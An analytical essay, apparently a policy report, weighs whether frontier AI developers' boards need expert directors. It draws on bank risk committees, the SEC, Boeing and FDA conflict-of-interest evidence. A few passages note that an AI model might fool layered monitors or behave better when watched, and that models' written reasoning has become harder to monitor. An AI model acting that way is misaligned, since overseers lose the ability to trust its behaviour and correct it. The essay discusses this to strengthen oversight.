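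It is less clear what a bank's expert needs to know. Another regulator, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, proposed a similar requirement for banks with at least $10 billion in assets but later withdrew it. Bank Director's *What's a Risk Expert?* said the proposed wording "doesn't exactly nail it down". GARP (2024), an association that certifies risk managers, found that about a third of risk committee members at large banks had no direct experience of banking, bank regulation or bank risk management. Some came from the military or cybersecurity. GARP has an interest in seeing more risk managers on boards, but the figure suggests that banks have met the requirement for one expert without going much further.

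Two banks subject to the rule collapsed in 2023. Wishnick (2026) recounts in *The Federal Reserve's Risk Committee Regime* that Silicon Valley Bank's risk committee tolerated breaches of the bank's own limits and approved transactions that increased its exposure to rising interest rates. In 2021, Credit Suisse lost $5.5 billion lending to one rich person's investment firm while its US risk committee was responsible for overseeing risk.

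Wishnick argues that risk managers learn their trade in firms that put shareholders first, and that a bank's shareholders want more risk than is good for everyone else. He doesn't think the main problem was ignorance. Suppose a bank's shareholders have $5 billion at stake, and the bank has an even chance of gaining $10 billion or losing $20 billion. On average the bet loses $5 billion. But the shareholders can't lose more than their $5 billion, and depositors, creditors or the government cover the rest of any loss, so on average the shareholders gain $2.5 billion. A director who worked for the shareholders would vote for the bet even if they understood it perfectly.

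A frontier developer can be in the same position, because a dangerous model could do far more damage than the company could pay for. Research-level knowledge helps a director see the danger but doesn't settle whose losses the director should count. Wishnick found that the risk committee charters of ten of the 16 largest banks didn't mention the bank's safety and soundness or the stability of the financial system. OpenAI's agreement with California handles this better by keeping stockholders' interests out of safety decisions.

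### Why the SEC dropped the cybersecurity rule

In March 2022 the SEC proposed that companies disclose which directors, if any, had expertise in cybersecurity. The proposal listed signs of expertise, such as past jobs and certificates, but did not define the term. In July 2023 the SEC dropped the proposed disclosure and adopted the rest of its cybersecurity rule by three votes to two, according to Mintz's *SEC Adopts Final Cybersecurity Rules for Public Companies* (2023).

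The SEC's main reason, given in SEC (2023), was that managers design and run most of a company's cybersecurity defences, and directors with broad experience of risk and strategy often oversee them well without specialist knowledge. The SEC also doubted that investors in every company needed the information. A company that considered an expert essential would probably say so in the general account of its cybersecurity governance that the final rule requires.

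Companies and their advisers had raised more practical objections. They said there were too few specialists, that small companies would find it hardest to recruit one, and that money spent on a director might be better spent on defences. They also warned that hostile governments might spy on the named experts, or that hackers might try to embarrass them. The most interesting objection came from the National Association of Corporate Directors, which said an expert "cannot make up for poor oversight processes" (quoted in IR Impact's *SEC adopts cyber-security rules without director expertise element*, 2023).

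This is probably the strongest official endorsement of generalist directors, but it applies poorly to frontier developers. The SEC was writing for thousands of companies, including restaurant chains and furniture makers, for which hacking is one risk among dozens. For OpenAI or Anthropic, the next model's abilities are both the product and the main danger. In their advice to ordinary companies, Gesser and colleagues likewise accept that AI is so fundamental to a very small share of businesses that their boards need an expert.

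The SEC's main reason would also be an argument against the accounting rule. Managers prepare a company's accounts too, and the audit committee only oversees them, yet Congress wanted investors to know whether that committee included an expert. The difference may be partly political, since Congress had ordered the accounting rule after a scandal, while the cybersecurity rule had no such mandate.

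The SEC declined to define "cybersecurity" because the field was changing so quickly that any definition might soon be out of date. A legal definition of an AI safety expert would have the same problem, and might soon favour people whose expertise is in testing outdated models.

### Do expert directors make a measurable difference?

Economists have compared companies with and without expert directors, but the results are hard to interpret because companies choose their directors. An honest company may be more likely to recruit people who would catch it cheating, which would make its experts look more effective than they are. If a company in trouble recruits an expert to help, the expert may look harmful. In *Board Structure, Director Expertise, and Advisory Role of Outside Directors*, Kang describes the evidence on expertise as mixed, largely for this reason.

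*Industry Expertise of Independent Directors and Board Monitoring* (Wang, Xie and Zhu, 2015) is the most encouraging study. It covers 445 large US companies, excluding banks and utilities, from 2000 to 2007, or 2,744 company-years. A director counted as an industry expert if he or she had been an executive or director at another company in the same broad industry. Such directors might be better at spotting tricks, or they might go easy on managers who remind them of themselves, so Wang and colleagues tested which effect was stronger.

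The study tested for signs that managers were adjusting profits. Companies often record income or costs before or after cash changes hands. A statistical model can estimate how large these timing differences, called accruals, should be. A big gap between the estimate and the company's accounts, in either direction, is a warning sign. In this sample, the gap averaged 5% of a company's assets.

In the regression, a rise from 0 to 100% in the share of industry experts among the audit committee's independent members went with a fall of 0.032 in the gap. No real committee changes that much. A quarter of the committees had no industry experts, and at the upper quartile the share was 40%. The effect of moving from one to the other is

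0.4 × 0.032 ≈ 0.013

which is about a quarter of the average gap of 0.05. The uncertainty is considerable. The reported margin of error implies a 95% range for the reduction of roughly 6% to 45%. The same change in the committee also went with a drop of 1.6 percentage points in the chance that a company had deliberately misstated its accounts and later had to correct them, from an average of 8.4%. That second result is statistically weaker.

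Wang and colleagues did more than most to deal with selection. For the accruals, they compared each company with itself in different years, which removes any permanent difference between honest and dishonest companies. They also used the fact that companies tend to recruit directors locally but avoid executives from direct competitors. A company with many neighbours in related businesses therefore has more industry experts to choose from, for reasons that may have nothing to do with its accounting. The result held when they used only this source of variation. It could still be wrong if being in a business cluster affects a company's accounts in some other way, but it is better evidence than a simple correlation.

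Industry experts had a clear effect only when they sat on the audit committee, and their share of the whole board made no significant difference. This supports putting AI experts on the committee that reviews models, as OpenAI has done. The effect was also concentrated in companies that outsiders find hard to assess, which surely include frontier developers.

Directors with industry experience from the past ten years seemed to limit abnormal accruals better than directors with older experience. But the estimate for older experience was very imprecise, and older experience also helped on another measure, a score that predicts serious misstatements. If recent experience does matter more, that is a problem for AI boards, because someone who left research ten years ago has never worked on anything like today's models.

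The share of audit committee members with accounting or finance credentials, which is close to what section 407 promotes, was almost unrelated to any of the three measures in the main regressions. Other researchers have found that accounting experts reduce misstatements, but Wang and colleagues' result suggests that general training in reading accounts may be less useful than knowing how a particular business works.

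### Whose interests did the bankers serve?

*Financial expertise of directors* (Güner, Malmendier and Tate, 2008) found that bankers on the boards of companies outside finance influenced those companies' decisions, though not always to the shareholders' benefit.

Güner, Malmendier and Tate's 2007 manuscript covers 282 large US companies from 1988 to 2001. Without financial experts on the board, a typical company invested an extra 36 cents for each extra dollar it earned. Adding a commercial banker to the board cut this by about 12 cents, which suggests the company was relying more on borrowed money.

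The extra lending went to companies that already had good credit and seemed to have poor investment opportunities. It also depended on whether the director's own bank was a lender to the company. Companies that struggled to borrow, where a banker's help would have been good for shareholders, did not get the extra lending. The bankers may have sincerely believed in these loans, but the pattern is what we would expect if they were finding safe customers for their banks.

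The results were similar for investment bankers, who earn fees from takeovers and bond sales. In the five days around a takeover bid, bidders with an investment banker on the board lost about 1% more of their value than other bidders, and they also lost more over the next three years. These directors seemed to reduce the fees their companies paid to sell bonds, except when their own bank handled the sale.

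The evidence on commercial bankers is fairly good, because the economists could compare each company with itself over time and also found a natural experiment. A banking crisis made bankers less attractive as directors between 1976 and 1985, so companies that happened to fill many seats in those years ended up with fewer bankers. Using only these differences in the number of bankers, the economists found the same effect on investment, though with less certainty. When they repeated the test with directors appointed in the decade before the crisis, the effect disappeared, as expected.

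The study included no such test for investment bankers, so those results are correlations. A company determined to make big acquisitions may well invite an investment banker onto its board, and the acquisitions might have been just as bad without one. The study also provides little evidence about accountants, who made up only 0.5% of the directors.

Financial experts without these conflicts had no measurable effect on the decisions in the study. The average finance professor on a board may not care much about loans either way, whereas a director who works for a lender has a strong reason to care. An AI company would be wrong to conclude from this result that only conflicted experts have any influence.

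The most troubling evidence on expert directors comes from bank boards. In *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance*, Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2014) studied US bank holding companies before and during the 2008 crisis. Banks whose independent directors had more financial expertise took more risk before the crisis. They performed slightly better than other banks in that period and much worse during the crisis. The three economists found no sign that powerful chief executives had picked experts who would approve anything, and concluded that the directors had supported risks that looked good for shareholders at the time.

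This is also a correlation. A bank that planned to expand into complicated mortgage securities had good reason to recruit directors who understood them, and it might have taken the same risks under a board of generalists. Banks could also lose heavily without expert directors. Wang and colleagues cite a press report that Citigroup had no independent director with extensive banking experience before its enormous losses on mortgages.

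A later study, *Does Independent Industry Expertise Improve Board Effectiveness?*, is more favourable. Banks whose independent directors had financial expertise were more likely to force out their chief executives and to replace them with outsiders. After these dismissals the banks performed better and took less risk. Expertise may have given the directors the confidence to act and helped them pick a better replacement. But when a chief executive is fired for reckless lending, risk will probably fall under almost any successor, so the directors' expertise may explain less of the improvement than it seems to.

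The findings of the two banking studies may be compatible. Expert directors may be better at removing a chief executive who is losing money, and also more willing to support one who is making money by taking risks the directors believe they understand. Experts on a frontier developer's board could easily behave the same way, voting for a faster release because they feel confident they know what the model can do.

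### Boeing before and after the 737 MAX crashes

Boeing's 737 MAX had software that could automatically push the plane's nose down based on readings from a single sensor. When the sensor gave false readings, the software pushed the nose down repeatedly. A Lion Air flight crashed in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In Delaware, shareholders sued Boeing's directors for failing to oversee safety.

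Such lawsuits rarely get far, because shareholders must show that directors acted in bad faith, for example by completely failing to oversee the company or by deliberately ignoring warnings. In September 2021, Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn ruled that the case against the directors could go ahead. There had been no trial, so she was deciding only whether the shareholders' allegations, if true, would support their claim.

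According to those allegations, which drew on Boeing's own board papers, no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, and the board didn't discuss the subject regularly. Managers weren't required to report to the board on safety, and what they did report was mostly favourable. Warnings raised inside the company never reached the directors. The board held its first call about the Lion Air crash more than three weeks after it happened, and attendance was optional.

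The board mainly lacked information, and had done very little to get it. Zurn's criticisms had little to do with the directors' knowledge of aircraft. The chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, was an aerospace engineer. Another director, David Calhoun, had run General Electric's aircraft engine business, and Lawrence Kellner had run Continental Airlines. They would probably have understood a warning that one faulty sensor could bring down a plane.

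Boeing's board created an Aerospace Safety Committee in August 2019. Its first chair was Edmund Giambastiani, a retired admiral who had spent his career in nuclear submarines. The other members were Kellner and Lynn Good, who ran a large electricity company. All three came from industries where a mistake can kill many people, though none of them designed aircraft. Two years later the board added David Joyce, a former head of General Electric's aviation business, and Stayce Harris, a retired Air Force general who had also been an airline pilot.

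The directors settled the lawsuit in November 2021 without admitting wrongdoing, and their insurers paid Boeing $237.5 million. Boeing agreed to appoint another director within a year, with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety oversight. It also agreed to provide an ombudsman for employees' concerns. The description of the new director was broad, like the SEC's definition of a financial expert, so an airline executive who had never looked closely at a safety analysis could have qualified.

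On January 5, 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 a few minutes after takeoff. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents, found that four bolts meant to hold the panel in place were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the panel so that others could repair nearby rivets, but nobody had recorded this, so no inspector knew to check that the bolts had gone back in.

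By then the safety committee was more than four years old, and the board had more aviation experience than before the crashes. The investigators found that Boeing had repeatedly had problems with how it removed parts and recorded their removal, and criticised the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for failing to make the company fix them. A board's safety committee can find a repeated problem like this if it asks for the factory's audit results and reads them, though even an expert director could not have been expected to notice four missing bolts.

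An expert panel working for the FAA, which had started its review before the accident, reported on Boeing's safety culture the following month. It found a disconnect between senior managers and other employees, some of whom doubted that they could raise concerns without retaliation. A board committee that meets mainly with senior managers will tend to hear a more favorable account than other employees would give.

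One accident is not enough to judge whether the new directors made Boeing safer. Serious failures are rare, and one might have happened even under a much better board. The 2024 failure also came from manufacturing, whereas the crashes came from the plane's design. The 2024 failure does show that expert directors can do little about problems that nobody records or reports. OpenAI had a similar problem with its agents' messages in May 2026. In both cases, the people who first had the evidence worked several levels below the board and had no clear reason to pass it up.

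### Checking claims without settled standards

Expert directors in accounting and aviation have tools that don't yet exist for AI. If a finance chief tells the audit committee that the company has set aside enough for bad debts, an accountant on the committee can check the written rules, compare the figure with those of similar companies, and see whether last year's estimate turned out to be right. An outside auditor will have done much of this already. If management tells an AI company's board that its testers tried hard enough to bring out a model's abilities, an expert director has no agreed rule for what counts as enough, and last year's tests were for a different model.

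In aviation, regulators expect any failure that could destroy an airliner to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Nobody could show this by testing alone. By the 3/n rule, it would take about three billion flight hours without a failure. Engineers instead combine parts whose failure rates they know. If each of two independent sensors fails once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is

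1/100,000 × 1/100,000 = 1 in 10 billion

The arithmetic depends on the sensors being independent and the software using both, but the 737 MAX software used only one. "What happens if this sensor fails?" is a standard question in aviation, and a director with the right background who had seen the design could have asked it and understood the answer.

AI developers also often describe several layers of safeguards, but they can't calculate the chance that all of them fail together, because nobody knows each layer's failure rate and the layers may not be independent. A model that can fool one monitor may well be able to fool the next. A model may also behave better when it is being watched, which an aircraft part can't do. Accounting is closer to AI in this respect, since managers may try to deceive their auditors, but auditors have had more than a century to learn the usual methods.

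A long accident record also helps experts quantify a danger. After the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the planes keep flying, but its estimate should have worried anyone, including a director who knew nothing about aircraft. Paul Christiano had no comparable record when he estimated the risk of losing control of AI.

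Banking is probably the closest of the three comparisons. Before 2008, banks had sophisticated models and plenty of data, but little of it came from a period when house prices fell across the whole United States. Their experts knew the models well, but many trusted the results too much. AI experts could make the same mistake with evaluations, particularly evaluations they helped to invent.

No one will soon repeat the statistical studies for AI, because there are perhaps a dozen frontier developers and outsiders have no agreed way to tell which of them made better safety decisions. Wang and colleagues, by comparison, had 445 companies and a usable measure of suspicious accounts.

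The lack of settled standards in AI makes an expert director more valuable, because generalists have no rulebook to consult, but it also makes the expert's mistakes harder for others to detect. An audit committee can manage with one accountant because the accounting rules and the outside auditor will expose many of that person's mistakes. A lone AI expert's mistakes might go unnoticed until a model has caused harm.

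## Expertise and independence compared across the cases

The table shows who had research-level knowledge in the main cases, what tied those people to the industry, and whether they had a vote.

| Case | Who had the knowledge | Ties | Vote | What is known to have followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's board, 2023 | Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist with a large stake in OpenAI | Yes | The board fired Altman, who returned four days later |
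| OpenAI's first safety committee, May 2024 | Senior employees | Worked under Altman | No, the committee only advised the board | OpenAI replaced it with an independent committee |
| OpenAI's committee from September 2024 | Zico Kolter | Co-founded a company that could sell to AI developers | Yes | Two formal requests for delay; the Hugging Face break-in |
| OpenAI's committee since September 2026 | Kolter and Paul Christiano | Christiano worked at OpenAI until 2021 and was an Anthropic trustee | Yes | OpenAI paused training from September 20 to October 1 and delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, but there is no public account of the committee's part |
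| Anthropic's board | Dario Amodei | Chief executive and co-founder | Yes | No public case of directors overruling management |
| Anthropic's Trust since Christiano left | Nobody | | Elects directors and must approve some risk reports | Trustees reportedly encouraged a limited rollout of Mythos |
| Google DeepMind's councils | Senior researchers | Employees | Not on Alphabet's board | No public case of a council stopping a model |
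| METR's reviews of Anthropic | METR's researchers | Free model access and friends in the industry | No | Critical reviews and a revised risk report |

Every expert in the table has some past or present tie to the AI industry. Anthropic's trustees have the fewest ties, but none is an AI researcher. Kevin Frazier, who runs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that choosing five people for this role is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". It is also uncertain how much of the evidence they can follow.

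The biggest difference between the experts is whether they answered to the chief executive. Sutskever, the employees on OpenAI's first committee and DeepMind's councils all did, and none of them is publicly known to have stopped a release. Kolter and METR did not, and they account for two formal delays and several critical reviews. Independence from the company may therefore matter more than independence from the industry.

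The evidence for this is thin. Outsiders know about Kolter's two requests because he testified in a lawsuit, and an internal council could have blocked several models without the public finding out. The employees on OpenAI's first committee also deserve some credit, because the committee recommended the changes that made it independent, according to The Decoder.

Managers sometimes take precautions that slow development or require more computing without any visible push from directors. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed work on Astra because it could not "rule out critical cyber capabilities", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company's safety framework required the slowdown. Later that month OpenAI said its new security controls would increase the computing needed for parts of training by about 20% on average, according to Fortune's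 *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The committee may have pressed for either step, but nobody has said so publicly.

### Why expertise usually comes with ties

Few people can judge a frontier safety claim, and most of them learned how by working for AI companies or using the companies' money and models. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in 2026 have typical careers. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they write that Tomek Korbak came from Anthropic, that Jasmine Wang led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute between two periods at OpenAI, and that Mikita Balesni was a founding member of the safety organisation Apollo Research. Any of them could question a test report far better than a retired banker could, but only the banker would count as independent.

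The banker's independence is also limited, because someone with no other source of information relies on the company for both the facts and their interpretation.

Some ties probably do more harm than others. The best evidence comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which asks committees of outside scientists to vote on questions such as whether to approve a drug. *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014) covers 15,739 votes by 1,379 committee members from 1997 to 2011. Members with a financial interest only in the company whose drug was under review had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favor, compared with members who had no ties. The odds were 4.97 times as high for members who sat on advisory boards only for that company. They were 1.16 times as high for members with interests in both the company and its competitors, a difference that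 could easily be due to chance.

If members without ties sided with the company half the time, those odds would mean rates of about 60%, 83% and 54%. The result is a correlation, and companies may well invite scientists who already like their drugs. A later review, *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, also found mixed evidence that members' conflicts affect their votes.

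Still, the pattern is plausible, and it suggests that a frontier developer should worry more about a director who owns its shares than about one who has worked with several developers. But ties to competing developers may not offset each other when all the developers want the same thing. If every company wants a lower testing standard, for example, a director's friendships at four of them all give the director reason to accept it.

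### What an expert director adds

Expertise helps directors judge a test, and it may also make them more independent. Hambrick, Misangyi and Park (2015) point out in *The Quad Model for Identifying a Corporate Director's Potential for Effective Monitoring* that directors who can interpret evidence themselves depend less on the chief executive's account of it. They also expect a chief executive to make fewer dubious proposals if even one director is likely to see through them. If so, an expert director would be useful even in a year with no recorded objections.

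Hambrick and colleagues argue that directors need four qualities to be good monitors: independence, expertise in the subject, enough time, and the motivation to do unpleasant work. A board gains little if one director has the expertise and another has the independence, because it may have nobody who can both see a problem and pursue it. They did not test this theory, but it fits OpenAI in 2023, when Sutskever had the expertise and the outside directors had the independence.

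Time is a problem even for good candidates. Hambrick and colleagues doubt that people with demanding jobs elsewhere can monitor a company closely. Kolter runs a university department, and Christiano had a government job when he joined the board. Motivation is also harder to arrange at an AI developer than at an ordinary company. Directors are usually advised to buy enough shares to care how the company does, but that encourages them to protect shareholders, who may gain from a release that puts others at risk. A belief that the work matters seems a better motive. Christiano wrote that he was joining because "if OpenAI rises to the occasion we could significantly reduce risk".

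### Debevoise's case against a designated expert

In a memo, Gesser and colleagues at the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton set out the main arguments for managing without an AI expert on the board. The D&O Diary, a blog about directors' liability, dates the memo to April 15, 2026. The lawyers warn that few people have both deep AI expertise and the other qualities a public company's director needs. They say such people often have investments in AI companies or business with suppliers, and that other directors may defer to the expert and argue less. They add that the board can get much of what it needs from managers, such as a chief technology officer, and from outside advisers.

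Gesser and colleagues were writing for companies in general, and they say the difficulties shouldn't stop a company that finds a good candidate. They allow for a few exceptions, which clearly include frontier developers, and each of their arguments changes when AI is a company's whole business.

The shortage of candidates matters less for frontier developers than for public companies generally. Thousands of public companies couldn't all find an AI researcher, but a dozen frontier developers with two experts each would need only 24. Finding 24 people without serious conflicts of interest would be harder, though probably not impossible.

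Managers are a much worse substitute for board expertise at a frontier AI developer than at a company that buys AI from someone else. A supermarket's chief technology officer has little reason to defend the AI, but at OpenAI or Anthropic, the managers who would explain a model to the board built it and want to release it. Outside advisers are a better substitute, but the board still has to choose them and judge their answers.

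The D&O Diary adds that a director recruited for one speciality takes the place of someone who knows how the business works. Commentators have also called for directors who specialise in cybersecurity, the environment, staff management and supply chains, and a board that gave each of them a seat would have little room for anyone else. At a frontier developer, however, knowing how the business works means understanding how models are trained and tested, so the argument supports having a researcher on the board.

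Generalist directors' deference to an expert colleague is also a serious problem at AI companies, and may be worse there because the evidence is so technical. But without such a colleague, generalists tend to defer to management, which seems more dangerous than deferring to a director whose job is to question management.

### Experts who share the same assumptions

Adding experts won't help much if they all share the same mistaken belief. Researchers in a small field read the same papers and use each other's tests. Companies also choose directors from a narrow group. Someone who thinks nobody should be building these models is unlikely to be invited to join a developer's board, or to accept.

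Researchers in the field sometimes question their own methods. Before they joined OpenAI, Korbak, Wang and Balesni started a paper with researchers from across the industry about monitoring the reasoning that models write out. Its title called this opportunity "fragile". Korbak later investigated why that reasoning had become harder to monitor in models of Astra's class. Researchers had anticipated the weakness, so their views seem less uniform than a sceptic might expect.

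Technical experts may miss risks outside their own field. In an Associated Press interview published by Fortune (2025), Kolter said his committee was "not just talking about existential concerns" but about all the safety and security problems of widely used AI. Those problems include chatbots that harm people's mental health, a harm that a physician or a teacher might recognise sooner than someone who studies attacks on neural networks.

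### When executives tell a strict board less

A board that is tough on executives may receive less information from them. Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira showed how this could happen in a theoretical model published in 2007.

In the model, a chief executive knows which group of projects is worth investigating. The board can add useful knowledge of its own, but only if it knows which group to look at. The executive prefers a slightly different project from the one that is best for shareholders, and also enjoys being in control. Sharing information brings better advice, but it also makes the board more likely to step in and choose the project itself. As Adams and Ferreira (2005), in *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, set it up, the executive shares information when

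value of better advice + value of better-informed intervention ≥ extra chance of losing control × value of control

Sharing information with the board increases an executive's chance of losing control, and the increase is larger when the board is more independent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that better advice is worth 10 to the executive, control is worth 100, and the value of a better-informed intervention is negligible. If informing a lenient board raises the chance of losing control by 5 percentage points, the expected loss is 5, so the executive shares the information. With a stricter board, the chance might rise by 20 points; the expected loss of 20 would then exceed the value of the advice, and the executive would withhold the information.

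Shareholders may therefore do better with a friendlier board. That conclusion doesn't easily apply to a frontier developer, because in the model a badly chosen project hurts only the company. A friendly board that hears everything and rarely objects would do little to protect people outside the company. *Advising and Monitoring CEOs*, which presents a later model, finds that powerful chief executives who pick their own directors may even prefer more monitoring than shareholders do.

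The warning that "simply increasing board independence is not sufficient to improve governance" still applies. The board also needs information that doesn't depend on the executive's goodwill. An expert director helps a little, because an executive has more reason to confide in someone who can give useful advice. But an expert is also better at finding grounds to intervene, which gives the executive a reason to share less, so the overall effect could go either way.

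Adams and Ferreira also consider splitting the work between two boards, as German companies do, with one advising the chief executive and the other supervising. The executive then speaks freely to the advisers, provided they don't pass the information on. OpenAI also has two boards, but nine of the Foundation's 11 directors sit on both, so an executive who confides in the company's board is talking to most of the people who supervise the company. OpenAI's agreement with California offers a better solution because it gives the committee's chair a right to information.

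Employees can also give a board information that doesn't come through the chief executive. Korbak and colleagues addressed their letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, among others, and argued that safety staff see risks before anyone else. They fear that OpenAI's handling of their dismissal has made former colleagues afraid to speak. They are one side in a dispute, and they acknowledge that there are other versions of events. If they are right about the fear, the committee has lost some of its best sources, and no board appointment would replace them.

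### Noticing a flaw and acting on it

A board stops a flawed safety claim only if someone notices the flaw and someone acts. Accounting researchers have long thought about auditors this way. *Measuring Audit Quality*, by Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, quotes Linda DeAngelo's 1981 definition of audit quality as the joint probability that an auditor discovers a breach and reports it.

In an example with invented numbers, an expert with ties to the industry notices 80% of flaws but acts on only 40% of those, or 32% of all flaws. An independent generalist notices 30% and acts on 90% of those, or 27% of all flaws.

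| Who notices | Who acts | Share of flaws stopped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expert with ties | The same expert | 0.8 × 0.4 = 32% |
| Independent generalist | The same generalist | 0.3 × 0.9 = 27% |
| Expert with ties | Independent generalists | 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% |

The expert and the generalist do about equally badly alone, for opposite reasons. Together they stop more than twice as many flaws as either would alone. The 40% is not a criticism of experts. Hambrick and colleagues cite research showing that directors who acted against one chief executive were shunned on their other boards. An AI researcher who expects to spend another 20 years in a small field has at least as much to lose.

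The 72% figure depends on several assumptions. The expert has to report every flaw, including those they wouldn't act on themselves, and the generalists have to act on the expert's warning as readily as on a problem they found themselves. The evidence has to reach the board, and the board needs the power to act on it. The calculation also ignores false alarms, which take up time and make the next warning less persuasive.

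The assumption about reporting is the weakest, because whatever discourages an expert from acting may also discourage them from speaking. If the expert reports only the 40% of noticed flaws they would have acted on, the board stops about 29% (0.8 × 0.4 × 0.9), and nearly all the benefit of combining them disappears.

Deference could make things worse still. Suppose the expert reports 60% of the flaws they notice, and the generalists act on only half of those reports because management disputes them and they can't tell who is right. The board then stops 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 24%, of the flaws. If the generalists have also stopped looking for flaws and left that to the expert, the board does worse than it would with no expert.

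If executives respond to this stricter board by leaving some flaws out of its papers, the share of flaws it stops falls from 72% in proportion to the share left out. If fewer than about 44% of flaws reach the board, it stops less than the 32% that the expert alone would have stopped with full information.

A truly independent expert who noticed 80% of flaws and acted on 90% of those would also stop 72%, without relying on a handover. Hambrick and colleagues recommend this kind of director. Most of the possible remedies are meant either to produce such directors or to make the handover more reliable.

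### Possible remedies

Hambrick and colleagues expect two well-qualified directors to do far more good than one, because colleagues find it easy to dismiss a lone objector. They cite experiments in which groups working on factual problems usually adopted the right answer only when at least two members had it. A second expert also makes it more likely that someone will report a flaw. If one expert notices 80% of flaws and reports 60% of those, and the generalists act on 90% of reports, the board would stop 43% of flaws. With two such experts, the figure rises to 66% if they notice and report flaws independently of each other. Real experts with similar training would miss many of the same flaws, so the gain would be smaller. A developer should therefore look for a second expert from a different part of the field, as OpenAI did.

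**Academics and government scientists.** University researchers don't answer to a developer's chief executive, but they may consult for the industry, start companies or need its models for their work. Government scientists have fewer commercial ties and may have tested models from several companies. But when one of them joins a board while in office, the public can lose that person's help, as happened when Christiano recused himself from model evaluations. Recruiting people after they leave government would avoid most of this problem.

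**Divestment and waiting periods.** A director can sell shares in a developer, and the FDA evidence suggests that a stake in one company is the kind of tie most worth removing. The sale may be expensive for the director and hard to arrange if the company is private, but the board loses no knowledge. A waiting period between working for a developer and joining its board would leave a director with outdated ideas about testing if they spent three years away from the field, but not if they spent that time at an outside evaluator.

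When a conflict of interest remains, the FDA either excludes the member from the meeting or grants a waiver, for example because it needs that person's expertise. It must disclose the financial interest and the reasons for the waiver at least 15 days before the meeting. GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, examined 17 meetings of committees that review opioids, with about 29 members invited to each. The FDA excluded members 15 times, or about 3% of invitations, and granted one waiver. It also let members take part seven times even though their relationships might have looked like a conflict.

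AI developers could copy the FDA's disclosure practice by publishing each director's interests and explaining why the board needs that person anyway. Excluding directors with conflicts would be harder. An FDA committee reviews drugs from many companies, so a member with a conflict can miss one meeting and attend the next, but a director with a large stake in OpenAI has a conflict at nearly every board meeting. Even the FDA has struggled to explain its rules, and GAO found that the agency still hadn't finalised guidance that a law had required more than 13 years earlier.

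**An expert chair with an independent majority** is the closest match to the third row of the illustration. The chair decides what the committee discusses and which evidence it asks for, and the other members supply most of the votes. OpenAI's committee has roughly this design, although one of its generalists, Adam D'Angelo, runs a company that is a major OpenAI customer. Large US banks instead have an independent chair and at least one risk expert among the members. An expert chair seems better for AI, because the person setting the agenda needs to know which tests are missing. In either case, the committee should hear directly from the staff who ran the tests. The Decoder reported that senior managers would brief OpenAI's committee on major releases, and a committee that heard only from them would depend on the people it is supposed to check.

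**Basic training for all directors** is the cheapest remedy. In the illustration, generalists who learned to notice 36% of flaws instead of 30% would match the expert acting alone. Training would also help them understand an expert's warning and keep asking questions after the expert has spoken. Gesser and colleagues suggest that management and outside advisers can both teach the board. At a frontier developer, management shouldn't do all the teaching, because directors would learn to see the tests the way the people who designed them do. An outside evaluator could give the directors an old test report with a known flaw and see whether they find it.
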